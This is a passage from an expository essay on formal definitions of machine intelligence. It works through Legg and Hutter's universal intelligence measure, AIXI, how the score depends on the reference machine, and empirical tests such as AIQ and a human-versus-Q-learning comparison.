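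This stage theory improves on Piaget's in an important way. Researchers can estimate λ without testing for any of these skills, so the theory escapes Brainerd's charge of circularity. But Hoogland and colleagues found the boundaries between stages by looking back over the training record, and nobody seems to have used λ to predict a new stage in a language model in advance. The worked example shows why this would be hard, since we could calculate the switch only by already knowing the loss and λ of the solution that the learner had not yet reached.

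The theory can still make predictions of another kind. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) uses it to derive that a single training example's effect on what a network does should rise and fall during training, with peaks at the transitions between stages. Researchers can test this prediction, and it might have been false, but it describes what a transition looks like without predicting when one will happen or what ability it will bring.

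### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues think that results like these are the beginnings of a science, which they call *learning mechanics*. They compare scaling laws to the laws of Kepler and Boyle, which scientists found by measurement before anyone could derive them from more basic principles. They want the new theory to start from the basic equations of training and make exact predictions that experiments can check, and they want its limits stated openly. They list predicting scaling laws as an open problem, so for now engineers mostly have to measure the exponents by training models.

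Simon and colleagues say that such a theory will mainly describe coarse totals and averages, as the physics of gases describes pressure without following each molecule. The loss is one of these totals. A theory that let engineers calculate it without training hundreds of models would save a lot of money and might make training safer. But to predict whether the next model will pass the card-sorting test, they would still need a way to get from the loss to performance on that one task.

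## The universal intelligence measure, worked through

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed a single score for how well an agent does in every situation that a computer could simulate. They wanted it to apply to people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots, so they couldn't start from a list of human abilities. They collected ten definitions of intelligence, most of them by psychologists, and looked for what these had in common. In nearly all of them, an individual deals with an outside world, succeeds or fails at something there, and has to cope with situations it couldn't foresee. Legg and Hutter summed this up as "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

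The definition doesn't include reasoning, planning or memory. Legg and Hutter treated intelligence as the effect of whichever such capacities an agent has, regardless of how the agent works inside. A gigantic table of ready-made answers would count as intelligent if it did well enough. The definition therefore measures how much intelligence a system has without dividing it into component abilities.

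### Agents, environments and rewards

An *agent* is whatever chooses actions, and its *environment* is whatever it acts on. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a *reward*, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but an environment can give rewards for winning a game, solving a puzzle or anything else. Legg and Hutter borrowed the idea of using rewards from animal training, where the trainer can't explain the task in words and so uses treats.

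In the Two Coins Game, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the reward is $1 or nothing. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so the player should always guess 1. But if each coin lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up in 64% of tosses and one head in only 32%, so a player who notices the bias should switch to guessing 2.

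A *policy* is the agent's complete rule for choosing actions. It gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. "Always guess 1" is a policy, and so is "count the heads and switch if the coins seem biased". In the mathematics, the agent is its policy, written π. An environment, written μ, is the same kind of rule, but it gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history.

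The agent's *value* in an environment is the total reward it can expect to collect there. Defining this total requires a way to compare early rewards with late ones. Suppose a steady agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a round, while an explorer earns only 0.2 a round for 80 rounds and 1.0 a round after that. After 100 rounds the steady agent has about 90 and the explorer 36, but the explorer catches up at round 640 and leads from then on. Shrinking rewards by, say, 5% for each round of delay would settle the comparison, but it would give the agent little reason to look more than about 20 rounds ahead, and some tasks need more foresight. Legg and Hutter instead required that the total reward in any environment never exceed 1. Each environment then has its own schedule of rewards, which determines how much speed matters there.

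The playground slide example shows why planning ahead matters. In each round, an agent at the bottom can rest or climb. Resting in round k pays 2^−(k+4), and climbing pays nothing. After a climb, the agent slides down in the next round whatever it does, and sliding in round k pays 2^−k. An agent that looks only at the next reward will always rest and earn 1/16 in total, while one that climbs at every chance earns about 1/3.

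### Why simple environments count for more

No single environment is enough to measure intelligence. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, proved this for deterministic agents and environments. For any agent in any one environment, another agent can earn exactly the same reward by repeating the first agent's actions in order and ignoring everything it observes. The second agent would usually fail if the environment changed.

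Legg and Hutter included every environment that a computer program could describe. This covers games of chance, since a program can specify the probabilities of a coin toss without predicting the result. The list is infinite, so they couldn't weight every environment equally and add up the values. Instead, they gave simpler environments more weight.

The universal intelligence measure defines simplicity using *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it with a loop, while a typical random string of the same length has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it. These lengths depend on the *reference machine*, the computer that runs the programs. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a suitable choice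 of machine can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on one chosen environment.

An environment of complexity K gets a weight of 2^−K, so each extra bit halves it. This is like writing programs by tossing a coin for each bit, where a particular 5-bit program would turn up once in 32 tries and a particular 20-bit program about once in a million.

The agent's universal intelligence, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is its value in each environment multiplied by that environment's weight, summed over all environments:

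Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

The weights add up to no more than 1, and so does the score.

### A chess specialist and a simple learner

Suppose there are only three environments. One rewards an agent whenever its action differs from its previous one, so the best policy is to alternate. The others are the slide and chess. The complexities and values are invented for illustration, and a real program for chess would need far more than 20 bits. In the original versions of the first two environments, rewards shrink so fast that a learner would miss most of them, so this example assumes rewards that shrink more slowly and add up to 1 for perfect play.

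| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Chess specialist's value | Simple learner's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating actions | 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Slide | 7 bits | 0.0078125 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Chess | 20 bits | 0.00000095 | 1 | 0 |

specialist: 0.00000095 × 1 = 0.00000095

learner: 0.03125 × 0.9 + 0.0078125 × 0.5 = 0.032

The learner's score is more than 30,000 times the specialist's. Also learning to play perfect chess would raise the learner's score about as much as improving at alternating from 0.9 to 0.90003.

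This is why Legg and Hutter ranked a very simple learner above Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue could only play chess, which has little weight in the measure. They pointed out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

The simple learner keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation. It takes the best one 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. It can't learn to alternate, because its table has no record of its own previous action. A better version remembers the last two rounds and learns to alternate, but it still mostly rests at the bottom of the slide. A version that also adds up the next two expected rewards will climb. Legg and Hutter argued that the score rises with each improvement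 and that an agent acting at random would score below all three. They reached this order by reasoning about the formula, without calculating any scores. This order shows that the definition matches common sense about simple agents, but they admitted that more complex agents are usually hard to rank. They didn't know where a human would rank, and thought some learning algorithms might not score far below one.

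### Does simplicity deserve the weight?

The specialist scores low because the measure favours simple environments. Legg and Hutter defended this choice from the agent's point of view. An agent has seen only part of its environment, and many explanations fit what it has seen. To choose among them it needs a further principle, usually Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits.

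Legg and Hutter pointed out that IQ tests already reward choosing the simplest rule that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and its next term is 58. Test designers mark 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler.

The razor can also lead an intelligent agent to disaster. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and points to each in turn, asking "Yes or no?" Anyone who says yes gets the note. After a dozen rounds an intelligent player will say yes every time, but the man plans to shoot anyone who says yes in round 13. A player not intelligent enough to spot the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter concluded that a test should reward good use of the razor on average, even if it sometimes leads to failure.

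The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome judging decisions across a wide range of environments but object to giving simpler environments more weight. They know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They also find the word "simplicity" vague and note that the universe contains simple and complex things together, from particles to galaxies. They describe the measure as an ordinary Bayesian average, in which someone chooses a probability for each possible state of the world and then calculates the expected result. Decision theorists also have methods that need no probabilities. *Maximin* picks the option with the best worst case. *Minimax regret* compares each option with the best available choice in each state of the world and picks the option whose largest shortfall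 is smallest.

These methods can change the ranking. Suppose someone has to choose between the chess specialist and the simple learner without knowing which of the three environments the agent will face. Both have a worst case of zero, so maximin ranks them equally. The learner could score as much as 1 below the specialist, in chess, while the specialist could score at most 0.9 below the learner, in alternation. Minimax regret therefore ranks the specialist higher.

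This shows how much the ranking depends on the weights, but ranking agents by worst case or by largest regret doesn't give a better universal measure. In some environments every agent earns nothing, so every agent's worst case over the full list is zero. Regret fails too, because for any agent there is an environment like a combination lock whose code that agent almost never tries but another agent enters at once. Every agent's largest regret is therefore close to 1. To use either method, someone would first have to limit the list to realistic environments, and Dominitz and Manski think that drawing up such a list is a large part of intelligence.

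Some unequal weighting also seems unavoidable. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, if every possible problem counts equally, every method does equally well on average. But this doesn't show that the extra weight should go to simple environments. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) defines a whole family of measures with the same form as Legg and Hutter's, in which the weights can be any numbers that aren't negative. Alexander thinks that 2^−K is biased towards agents that do well in simple environments. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet on his account an agent's score depends almost completely on the others. (There are so many complex environments that together they may still carry noticeable weight, but hardly any one of them matters by itself.)

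Legg and Hutter built on a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg doubts that agents need Occam's razor to learn under this theory. Such a need would help the case for simplicity. A Solomonoff predictor considers every hypothesis that a program can express, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and shifts weight towards those that predict well. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that it succeeds in the long run because every hypothesis starts with some weight above zero. If the true hypothesis starts with a weight of 2^−20, the predictor's total loss will be at most 20 bits more than that of someone who knew the truth from the beginning. Sterkenburg questions what the razor adds, because other weights would give a similar guarantee, with a smaller penalty for some hypotheses and a larger one for others.

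Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, tried to give the theory a stronger basis by deriving it from demands on an agent's behaviour, such as rationality and consistency over time. A more modest defence would treat the weights as part of what we mean by intelligence. The number-sequence example supports that reading fairly well, since it shows what people reward in a test. It is much weaker evidence about which environments an agent will meet, which someone would need to know before using the score to forecast the agent's performance.

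### AIXI, and why nobody can run it

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible universal intelligence. Hutter described it in 2000, and he and Legg later derived their measure from the same theory. At each step, AIXI does the following:

- It lists every environment that fits its history so far.
- It weights each one by 2^−K, adjusted for how well that environment predicted the history.
- It considers every course of action and works out the expected future reward, averaged over those environments.
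- It takes the first action of the best plan, then starts again.

In the three-environment example, AIXI would initially treat alternation as four times as likely as the slide and about 33,000 times as likely as chess. If it received a reward that only the slide could have produced, it would rule out the other two environments and start climbing.

Nobody can build this agent, partly because nobody can compute K. To find the shortest program that produces something, we would have to run all the shorter candidates. Some of them never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that there is no general method for determining which. Any program we find that produces the right output puts an upper limit on K, but we can't generally be sure that no shorter one exists. We can't compute the universal intelligence score either, because its exact weights depend on K and the sum has infinitely many terms.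 Legg and Hutter added that even if K were computable, AIXI's planning would take far too much computation.

A faster computer wouldn't solve the problem. Sterkenburg traces the argument for this to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose someone writes a program that predicts the next digit of any sequence of 0s and 1s. We can run it and, at each step, write down the digit it gave the lower probability. The resulting sequence follows a rule that a program can carry out, but the predictor will never learn it. So no program can learn every pattern that a program can produce.

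AIXI is also hard to approximate. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that no program can find AIXI's choice, even if it can keep revising its answer until it settles on one. They also found a version of AIXI that comes within any chosen margin of the best expected reward. A program can settle on this version's choice by revising its answer, but in general nobody could tell when the answer had stopped changing.

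Legg and Hutter acknowledged this and said they were offering a definition, not a test. They compared it to the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one with no pattern. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern, but a definition based on a fixed set of checks would be worse, because someone could build a regular sequence that passed them all. That seems a fair defence of the definition, but it doesn't help anyone who needs a score for a particular system. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) states that the measure isn't suitable for evaluating real agents directly.

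### Is a child as intelligent as an adult?

Legg and Hutter discussed a psychologist's definition of intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity". A young child learns and adapts quickly, but an adult knows more and avoids mistakes that a child would make. Legg and Hutter thought people disagree about which is more intelligent because they have different time scales in mind. We could ask whether someone can do a task immediately, after a little practice, or eventually. Someone might do it immediately only because they have experience, or eventually only because they were patient enough to try everything. The two decided that intelligence is the ability to learn as quickly as the problem allows.

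In the formula, learning counts only through the reward it earns, which depends on how each environment spreads its rewards over time. In the original alternation environment, each reward is half the size of the one before. A child who misses three rewards before spotting the pattern can get at most an eighth of the total, while an adult who alternates from the beginning gets all of it. If the same game gave equal rewards over a thousand rounds, the child would lose only 0.3%. The measure therefore gives no general answer to the question about children and adults, because the answer depends on how the two compare across all environments, which nobody can calculate.

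Universal intelligence also doesn't describe how a mind grows. Piaget's theory gives the order in which abilities appear, and a training curve shows how error falls over time, but this measure reduces an agent's whole future in an environment to one number. In an environment that lasted exactly 640 rounds, the steady agent and the explorer would have the same value, even though the steady agent hardly changed and the explorer changed radically after round 80.

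### What a high score guarantees

A very high score implies that an agent earns good average rewards in most simple environments and reasonable ones in many complex ones. The three-environment example lets us say exactly how much a given score guarantees. Perfect play in all three would score 0.0391, so the simple learner falls short by 0.0070. Even if we knew nothing else about it, we could work out the lowest value it could have in each environment by supposing that the whole shortfall came from there:

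lowest possible value = best possible value − shortfall / weight

This gives 0.775 for alternation and 0.1 for the slide. For chess the result is far below zero, so the score guarantees nothing about performance there. An agent would have the same total as the learner if it alternated perfectly and earned only 0.1 on the slide, or if it earned 0.775 at alternation and was perfect on the slide.

The guarantee weakens quickly as complexity rises. If the Wisconsin card-sorting game had a complexity of 30 bits, its weight would be so small that an agent could fail at it completely and lose less than a billionth of a point. Even AIXI doesn't earn the maximum in every environment, because it has to spend time finding out which one it is in. To predict how AIXI would do in a particular complex environment, a forecaster would need to study that environment.

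Even a perfect value isn't enough to predict which actions an agent will take. Legg and Hutter described a very complex environment that always gives the maximum reward, whatever the agent does. Every policy is perfect there, so we can't predict an agent's next action from knowing that it will receive the maximum. In less extreme cases, two agents can receive the same reward through different actions.

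The larger problem for prediction is that calculating an agent's exact score requires already knowing its value in every environment, including its value in the card-sorting game, which the forecaster wanted to predict. An estimate from a sample of environments would be more useful, because a tester could obtain it in advance and then check whether agents with higher scores also do better in environments outside the sample.

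## Testing universal intelligence: the reference machine and the experiments

An agent's universal intelligence depends on the reference machine. Suppose we replace the machine in the three-environment example with one that simulates chess whenever it reads the code 000. The new machine can still run any program written for the old one if seven 1s are added to the front. Chess now takes 3 bits instead of 20, while alternation takes 12 instead of 5 and the slide takes 14 instead of 7.

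| Environment | Old complexity | New complexity | New weight | Chess specialist's value | Simple learner's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating actions | 5 bits | 12 bits | 0.000244 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Slide | 7 bits | 14 bits | 0.000061 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Chess | 20 bits | 3 bits | 0.125 | 1 | 0 |

specialist: 0.125 × 1 = 0.125

learner: 0.000244 × 0.9 + 0.000061 × 0.5 = 0.00025

On the old machine, the learner scored more than 30,000 times as high as the specialist. On the new one, the specialist scores about 500 times as high as the learner, even though both agents would behave the same way and earn the same rewards.

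### Why the invariance theorem doesn't prevent this

A well-known result, the *invariance theorem*, seems to rule this out. It says that changing the reference machine changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant:

K_new(x) ≤ K_old(x) + c

Here c is the length of a translator that lets the new machine run the old machine's programs. In the example, the translator is the seven 1s, so c is 7. A similar limit holds in the other direction, but its constant must be at least 17 because chess became 17 bits shorter.

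An environment's weight is 2^−K, so each bit added to K halves the weight. Seven extra bits divide the learner's score by 2⁷, or 128, and 17 fewer bits multiply the specialist's by 2¹⁷, or 131,072, although a difference of 17 bits would hardly matter for a file of a million bits. A translator between two real programming languages would be much longer than 17 bits, and each further bit doubles the change that the theorem allows.

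The constant does less harm in pure prediction. A Solomonoff predictor with a poorly chosen reference machine makes some extra mistakes, but only a limited number over the whole sequence. The predictor sees the next digit whatever it guessed, so it can learn from its errors. An agent, however, sees only the results of the actions it takes. If its starting assumptions lead it to avoid an action, it may never find out they were wrong.

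### Two priors that ruin AIXI

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) states the problem as a set of theorems about AIXI. An agent's *prior* is the set of weights it gives to possible environments before it has seen anything. The reference machine determines AIXI's prior, so a bad machine gives it a bad prior.

The *indifference prior* gives every action the same expected reward. Suppose an agent lives for two rounds and can choose 0 or 1 in each. The reference machine treats the first two bits of any program as a key, and flips the agent's action in a round if the key's bit for that round is 1. The rest of the program is an ordinary environment, say one that rewards the agent for alternating. An agent that plays 0 and then 1 gets the reward if the key is 00 or 11, and an agent that plays 0 twice gets it if the key is 01 or 10. All four keys are equally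 likely, so the two agents have the same expected reward. The same holds for any other environment and any other policy, so every agent gets the same score, and AIXI's actions depend only on how it breaks ties.

This machine is easy to reject as contrived, because its key must be as long as the agent's lifetime. Even its shortest program is therefore longer than that lifetime. If the agent ran for a third round, its action in that round would matter again.

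The *dogmatic prior* is harder to dismiss. Leike and Hutter start with any policy that a program can carry out, such as "always rest". They then describe a trap, an environment that behaves just as AIXI would ordinarily expect while the agent follows the policy, but pays nothing for ever once the agent departs from it. They mix this trap with the ordinary prior:

new prior = ½ × trap + ε/2 × ordinary prior

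where ε is a small number they can choose. The two halves don't need to add up to one, because only their ratio affects AIXI's choices. With ε = 0.01, AIXI gives the trap a probability of 1/1.01, or about 99%. This figure never falls while AIXI follows the policy, because everything it sees is equally likely with or without the trap.

Departing from the policy earns reward only if there is no trap, so AIXI values departing at no more than 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099, even if it would bring the maximum reward without a trap. Following the policy has the same value as under the ordinary prior, so AIXI follows it whenever it expects to earn more than 0.01 by doing so. In the slide environment, always resting earns 1/16 and climbing earns about 1/3. Even if AIXI were sure that it was on the slide, with or without a trap, it would value resting at 0.0625 and climbing at only 0.0033. It would therefore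 always rest and never discover that climbing was safe.

Leike and Hutter draw several conclusions about the intelligence score:

- If AIXI has a dogmatic prior built around a terrible policy, its score on an ordinary machine can be as close to the minimum as they like.
- Even an AIXI with an ordinary prior can fail on a rigged scale. They take its first action and give 99.9% of the weight to an environment where that action leads to zero reward for ever and any other leads to full reward for ever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.
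- For any policy that a program can carry out, including doing nothing, some machine gives it a score within any chosen margin of the maximum.

An agent is *Pareto optimal* if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This definition needs no weights, but every agent satisfies it. Hutter had proved this for AIXI, and Leike and Hutter show it for all other agents. Whenever a rival acts differently from an agent, some environment gives full reward for the agent's action and none for the rival's.

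### What is left

These results rule out an objective ranking of agents by universal intelligence. They also show that knowing only that an agent is an AIXI isn't enough to predict its next action, because for any computable policy and any finite number of rounds, some reference machine makes AIXI follow that policy for all of those rounds. In a game that rewards correct guesses of each digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, a dogmatic AIXI might get only a third of them right, fewer than it would by tossing a coin.

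For a stated reference machine, the score is a definite quantity, although nobody can compute it exactly. AIXI gets the highest score on its own machine, and it still learns to predict the rewards of the policy it actually follows. Some guarantees about behaviour also still hold. An AIXI that cares only about the next reward isn't deterred by a threat of later punishment, so it succeeds at guessing sequences. In a class of environments where no mistake is permanent, an agent that looks further and further ahead will eventually do as well as possible.

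Adding deliberate exploration helps as well. BayesExp, an agent that the computer scientist Tor Lattimore described in 2013, gets close to the best achievable reward on average in the long run, whatever the reference machine. But Leike and Hutter doubt that this is a good standard. To meet it, BayesExp has to take actions that it estimates are very likely to be disastrous. An agent can even meet the standard by falling into a trap, because no other policy would do better from there.

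### The search for a natural machine

A machine with a special code for chess seems artificial, and in 2010 the physicist Markus Müller tried to define what that means. He imagined universal machines switching at random to simulating one another, with a switch more likely when the program needed for the simulation was shorter. If the share of time spent on each machine settled to a stable value, that share would measure how natural the machine was. Müller proved that no such stable set of shares exists.

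Hutter had also suggested requiring a short translator between the chosen machine and a standard one. Leike and Hutter point out that someone would still have to choose the standard machine. Judging by their figures, the requirement would probably also let in some bad machines. With ε = 0.001, the dogmatic machine needs only about 10 extra bits to run an ordinary program. For the standard machine to simulate the dogmatic one, the translator has to include the favoured policy, but a policy such as "always rest" is very short.

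Legg and the computer scientist Joel Veness discussed the choice of reference machine from a tester's point of view in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. A machine based on the programming language Lisp, which handles lists well, would favour environments built from lists, while one based on Prolog would favour logical rules. They thought that a complicated machine should ideally resemble the real world, perhaps with three-dimensional space and simple physics built in, so that each challenge occurred about as often in the test as in life. Such a test would be a much better basis for forecasts, but its designers would need to know how often each challenge occurs in life, which the definition was supposed to make unnecessary.

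### Testing agents on random programs

For their test, Legg and Veness chose a simple machine that runs BF, a programming language with only eight symbols. These move a pointer along a tape, change the number under it, read input, write output and loop. They added a ninth symbol that writes a random number, so environments could involve chance. In each round, the agent's action goes onto the input tape and the program runs. The first number the program writes is the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100, and the next is the agent's observation.

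Legg and Veness generated environments by choosing symbols at random until a program ended. This sampling gives simpler environments more weight without requiring anyone to compute Kolmogorov complexity. An earlier test required running more than two trillion programs to find the complexity of a single 15-symbol program. Legg and Veness discarded programs that never read or wrote anything or that took more than 1,000 steps in a round. They ran each remaining program twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero. An agent's score, which they called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), is its average reward.

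They tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 programs. One acted at random. Another, Freq, tracked the average reward of each action and ignored its observations. Three were versions of Q-learning, a standard method in which a program keeps a table of how much reward it can expect from each action in each situation. The most advanced was MC-AIXI, a program that approximates AIXI. With 100,000 rounds in each environment, the ranking from lowest to highest was:

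random < Freq < basic Q-learning < Q-learning with longer memory < Q-learning that sets its own learning rate < MC-AIXI

Legg and Veness had expected this order. With fewer rounds, MC-AIXI dropped in the ranking because it learns slowly, but the others stayed in order. Giving MC-AIXI more time to plan raised its score. The results stayed much the same when they changed the number of symbols on the tape or swapped the reward and the observation.

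The ranking could have come out wrong, so this is evidence that a simple machine chosen without much thought needn't behave like the dogmatic one. But they tried only BF, and changing its alphabet size is a much smaller change than giving chess a 3-bit code. They also compared the scores with their own expectations, not with the agents' results on separate tasks. An engineer choosing between two of these programs for a warehouse robot would still not know whether the one with the higher AIQ would do the job better.

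### A test that can stop at any time

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) wanted a test that could measure a person, an animal or a machine, fast or slow. They called it an *anytime* test because a tester could stop it at any moment and still get a rough score. The score would be more accurate the longer the test ran.

They thought that sampling environments by simplicity would waste most of the test. By their estimate, the 16 or so environments with a complexity of at most 4 bits would get about 95% of the weight, leaving 5% for more interesting ones. A genius who was careless with trivial problems would score badly. Choosing environments with long programs doesn't solve this, because an environment can have a high complexity and still be easy. Suppose only one sequence of 20 left or right turns leads to a complicated maze, and every other sequence leads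 to an empty room. A player who turns at random has about one chance in a million of finding the maze, so nearly everyone would think the environment was simple.

Their test therefore adapts to the player, giving harder environments to those who can cope with them. Instead of Kolmogorov complexity they used a version called Kt, which the mathematician Leonid Levin had proposed:

Kt = length of the program in bits + log₂(number of steps it takes to run)

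A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a value of 20 + log₂(1,024) = 30. Unlike K, this measure is computable, because a program that runs for too long can't be the best one. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also wanted environments that react quickly to the player's actions and in which random actions earn nothing on average.

An older test by Hernández-Orallo had already linked this kind of complexity to human results. Its questions were letter series such as a, d, g, j, where the answer is m, and he ranked them by Kt. People's scores on it correlated strongly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. This is impressive because the formula uses no human data, while IQ tests are based on a century of it. But specialised programs can also do well on IQ tests, so a good score on such series doesn't imply the same thing about a program as about a person.

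### Twenty people and a Q-learning program

*Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) examined whether interactive environments would separate people from simple programs any better. It compared 20 students and staff from a university department with Q-learning on a simplified version of the test that didn't adapt to the player.

The player moves around a small set of connected cells along with two objects called Good and Evil. Both objects repeat the same pattern of moves from different starting points. Good leaves a positive reward in each cell it visits, and Evil leaves a negative one. The instructions didn't mention any of this, so players had to discover which object to follow and where it would go next. The symbols on the screen were neutral shapes, because a skull for Evil would have given people a hint that the program couldn't use. The seven exercises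 ranged from 3 cells and 20 moves to 9 cells and 80 moves. Rewards were between −1 and 1, and acting at random would earn about 0.

| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between reward and complexity of the pattern | −0.257 | −0.444 |

The program came out slightly ahead, but chance could easily have produced the difference. With only 20 people tested, this result doesn't prove that there is no difference. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 in people's favour to 0.09 in the program's, which still rules out the large human lead that almost anyone would have expected.

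The comparison wasn't entirely fair. The researchers had tried 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning, each in 1,000 sessions, and kept the best. On the other hand, people could carry what they had learned from one exercise into the next. Insa Cabrera's master's thesis on the project, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (2011), reports the participants' answers to a questionnaire. Most hadn't understood how the exercises worked until about halfway through, by which time the patterns were getting harder to remember. The colours of the cells had also distracted them.

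The thesis also shows that an average of 0.25 may require little ability. In one world with 8 cells and 10,000 moves, a program that learned nothing and simply stepped onto Good whenever it was within reach averaged about 0.5. Q-learning eventually reached about 0.63, and a program that could see where Good and Evil were about to go reached 0.83. In the test with people, 20 to 80 moves were probably too few for either side to learn much of the pattern.

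Taken at face value, the test results mean that Q-learning is about as intelligent as a university researcher. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues rejected that conclusion and thought the test was probably not general enough. They blamed the test's bias toward simple environments, which leaves little room for social skills or for building on earlier knowledge. Legg and Veness suspected instead that the environments had the simple random structure that suits algorithms better than people.

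Both explanations could be right, but neither makes the score a good predictor of performance on other tasks. Someone who knew only the two averages would expect people and Q-learning to do about equally well at reading a map or making conversation, which this program couldn't do at all. The result shows that a test can follow the general idea of Legg and Hutter's definition and still fail to compare people with machines. It doesn't refute the definition itself, because nobody can compute the score the definition would give either player.

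### Repairs to the theory

François Chollet replaced the sum over all environments with a measure of how efficiently a system learns new skills. Other researchers have tried to fix or replace parts of the formal theory.

**Voting instead of weights.** In the 2019 paper on ultrafilters, Alexander treated two agents as candidates in an election. Each environment counts as one vote for the agent that earns more reward there, so there are no weights that depend on the choice of reference machine. A simple majority makes no sense with infinitely many voters, and even with a few it can rank agent A above B, B above C and C above A. Alexander instead decided which groups of environments win by using an *ultrafilter*, which is a collection of winning groups. For any group, either it or the group of all remaining environments must win, but not both. The overlap of any two winning groups must also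 be a winning group.

With only three environments, these conditions make one environment a dictator. If the dictator is chess, the specialist beats the learner, and if it is alternation or the slide, the learner wins. So the choice of ultrafilter matters as much as the choice of machine did. With infinitely many environments, there are ultrafilters without a dictator, but nobody can write one down explicitly. Under these ultrafilters, no finite group of environments can affect the result, so a tester could watch two agents in a billion environments without learning anything about which one ranks higher. Alexander proved theorems about the structure of such rankings, but they yield no testable prediction.

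In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, Michael Timothy Bennett (2023) criticized the preference for short programs. The length of a hypothesis depends on the language it is written in, and Bennett argued that length is a poor guide to whether the hypothesis will work on new cases. He proposed choosing the *weakest* hypothesis, the one that gives the right answers in the cases seen so far and otherwise rules out as little as possible. Such a hypothesis is compatible with more of the ways the task could continue. He proved that, if all tasks are equally likely, no other criterion does at least as well as weakness on every task and better on at least one.

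This repair has the clearest test. Bennett gave a program some examples of binary arithmetic, had it choose a rule, and checked whether the rule also worked on the remaining cases. The weakest rule worked on them between 1.1 and 5 times as often as the shortest one. The theory implied this result in advance, and the experiment could have contradicted it. But binary arithmetic is a tiny domain, and the advantage at the low end of that range is small. Treating all tasks as equally likely is also a choice of weights, much like the one that caused the original problem, and what counts as weak still depends on which statements the system's language can express. The experiment is evidence about how to build a better learner, but it doesn't show how to predict what an existing system will do.

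AIXI treats its environment as separate from itself, which is awkward when the environment contains other agents trying to predict AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a 2025 paper by Alexander Meulemans, Hutter and others, describes an agent that is part of its environment and predicts its own actions as well as its observations. If it meets an agent that runs a similar algorithm, it can treat its own likely choice as evidence about the other's. The paper shows that such agents can cooperate in situations where ordinary agents can't.

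That is quite a surprising claim about behaviour. But the universal version of the agent starts from a Solomonoff prior, so it still needs a reference machine, and like AIXI it can't actually be run. Engineers could build limited agents on the same principle and see whether they cooperate, though if they didn't, that might only show that the approximation was poor.

**Outputs per bit.** Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, leaves out environments and rewards and compares how much a system can do with how long its description is:

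intelligence density = log₂(number of independent outputs) / description length in bits

Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help describe the other. A multiplication table for the numbers up to ten has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its density is 6.6/700, or about 0.009. The method children learn at school takes about 800 bits to describe, including the small table it relies on, but works for numbers of any length. For two numbers of n digits, its density is 6.6n/800. At one digit this is slightly lower than the table's density, but it reaches 0.83 at a hundred digits and keeps growing. Choi says that a system *knows* a subject if its density grows without limit while its description stays the same length. A table can't do this because it needs more entries to cover longer numbers.

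Changing the reference machine adds at most a constant to the length of the description, so the choice of machine no longer affects whether the density grows. But the density grows for a multiplication program, a chess engine, a language model and a human brain, so this criterion doesn't rank them. The density itself could rank them on a particular task, but Choi accepts that it depends on how someone describes the system. For example, storing a neural network's parameters with 16 bits each instead of 32 doubles its density.

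Choi's classifications are calculated from the definition, so they don't test it. The definition does suggest a check, asking a question beyond the range of any table the system could have stored. A system that has the general rule should answer correctly, while a table will fail. To forecast the result, though, we would need to know beforehand both that the system has the rule and how reliably it applies it. We can't tell how many of a language model's 20-digit multiplications will be right from the fact that it can produce endless different answers from a fixed set of parameters.

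## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills: Chollet's measure and ARC

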